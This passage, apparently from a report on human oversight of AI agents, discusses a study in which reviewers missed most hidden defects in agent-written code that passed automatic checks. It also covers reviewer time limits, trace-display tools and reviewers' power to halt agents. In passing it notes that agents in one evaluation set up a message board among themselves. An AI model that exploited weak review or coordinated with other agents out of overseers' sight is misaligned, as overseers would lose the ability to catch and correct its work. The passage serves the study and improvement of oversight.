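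Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a laboratory version of this test in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the researchers had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal the problem.

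After the participants saw their results, they fixed 51% in the second round. The feedback may have helped, but so may practice, because every participant got feedback. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. If the pattern holds, planting an occasional error would measure a reviewer's attention but do little to maintain it.

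People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, but the firm's one minute per action still seems too short for catching subtle errors. A limit on requests per hour should probably leave enough time for the difficult requests.

### Tools and the authority to stop work

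Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone approving an agent's action has to keep in mind the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, and that current interfaces are not built to support this. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group, summarise and display traces. For order 5127, the most useful display would put the image of the supplier's letter next to the number in the payment request. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing such tools by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and recording how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

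The evidence for these practices is uneven. The laboratory study and Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands tested people supervising AI agents, who missed a great deal in both. Reid and colleagues cite fatigue and excessive trust in automation as causes, relying mainly on older research, including a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automated systems. That research is also the main support for keeping some decisions for people so that they retain their skills. Turan's case for sending less to reviewers rests on a simulation, and Reid and colleagues offer no measurements of how much load limits or trace tools help people who oversee dozens of agents.

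Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to a tool, undoing actions that have not yet taken effect, and switching to manual work. A reviewer who can only approve or reject could refuse the payment to 4477, but the number would stay in four other agents and the shared folder, and an agent could use it for the next invoice.

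That power is of little use unless people agree on when to use it. OpenAI's staff, for example, let the evaluation continue after finding the agents' message board. The firm could settle one such case in advance with a rule that, when a supplier's bank details change, payments to that supplier pause until someone confirms the change by phone.
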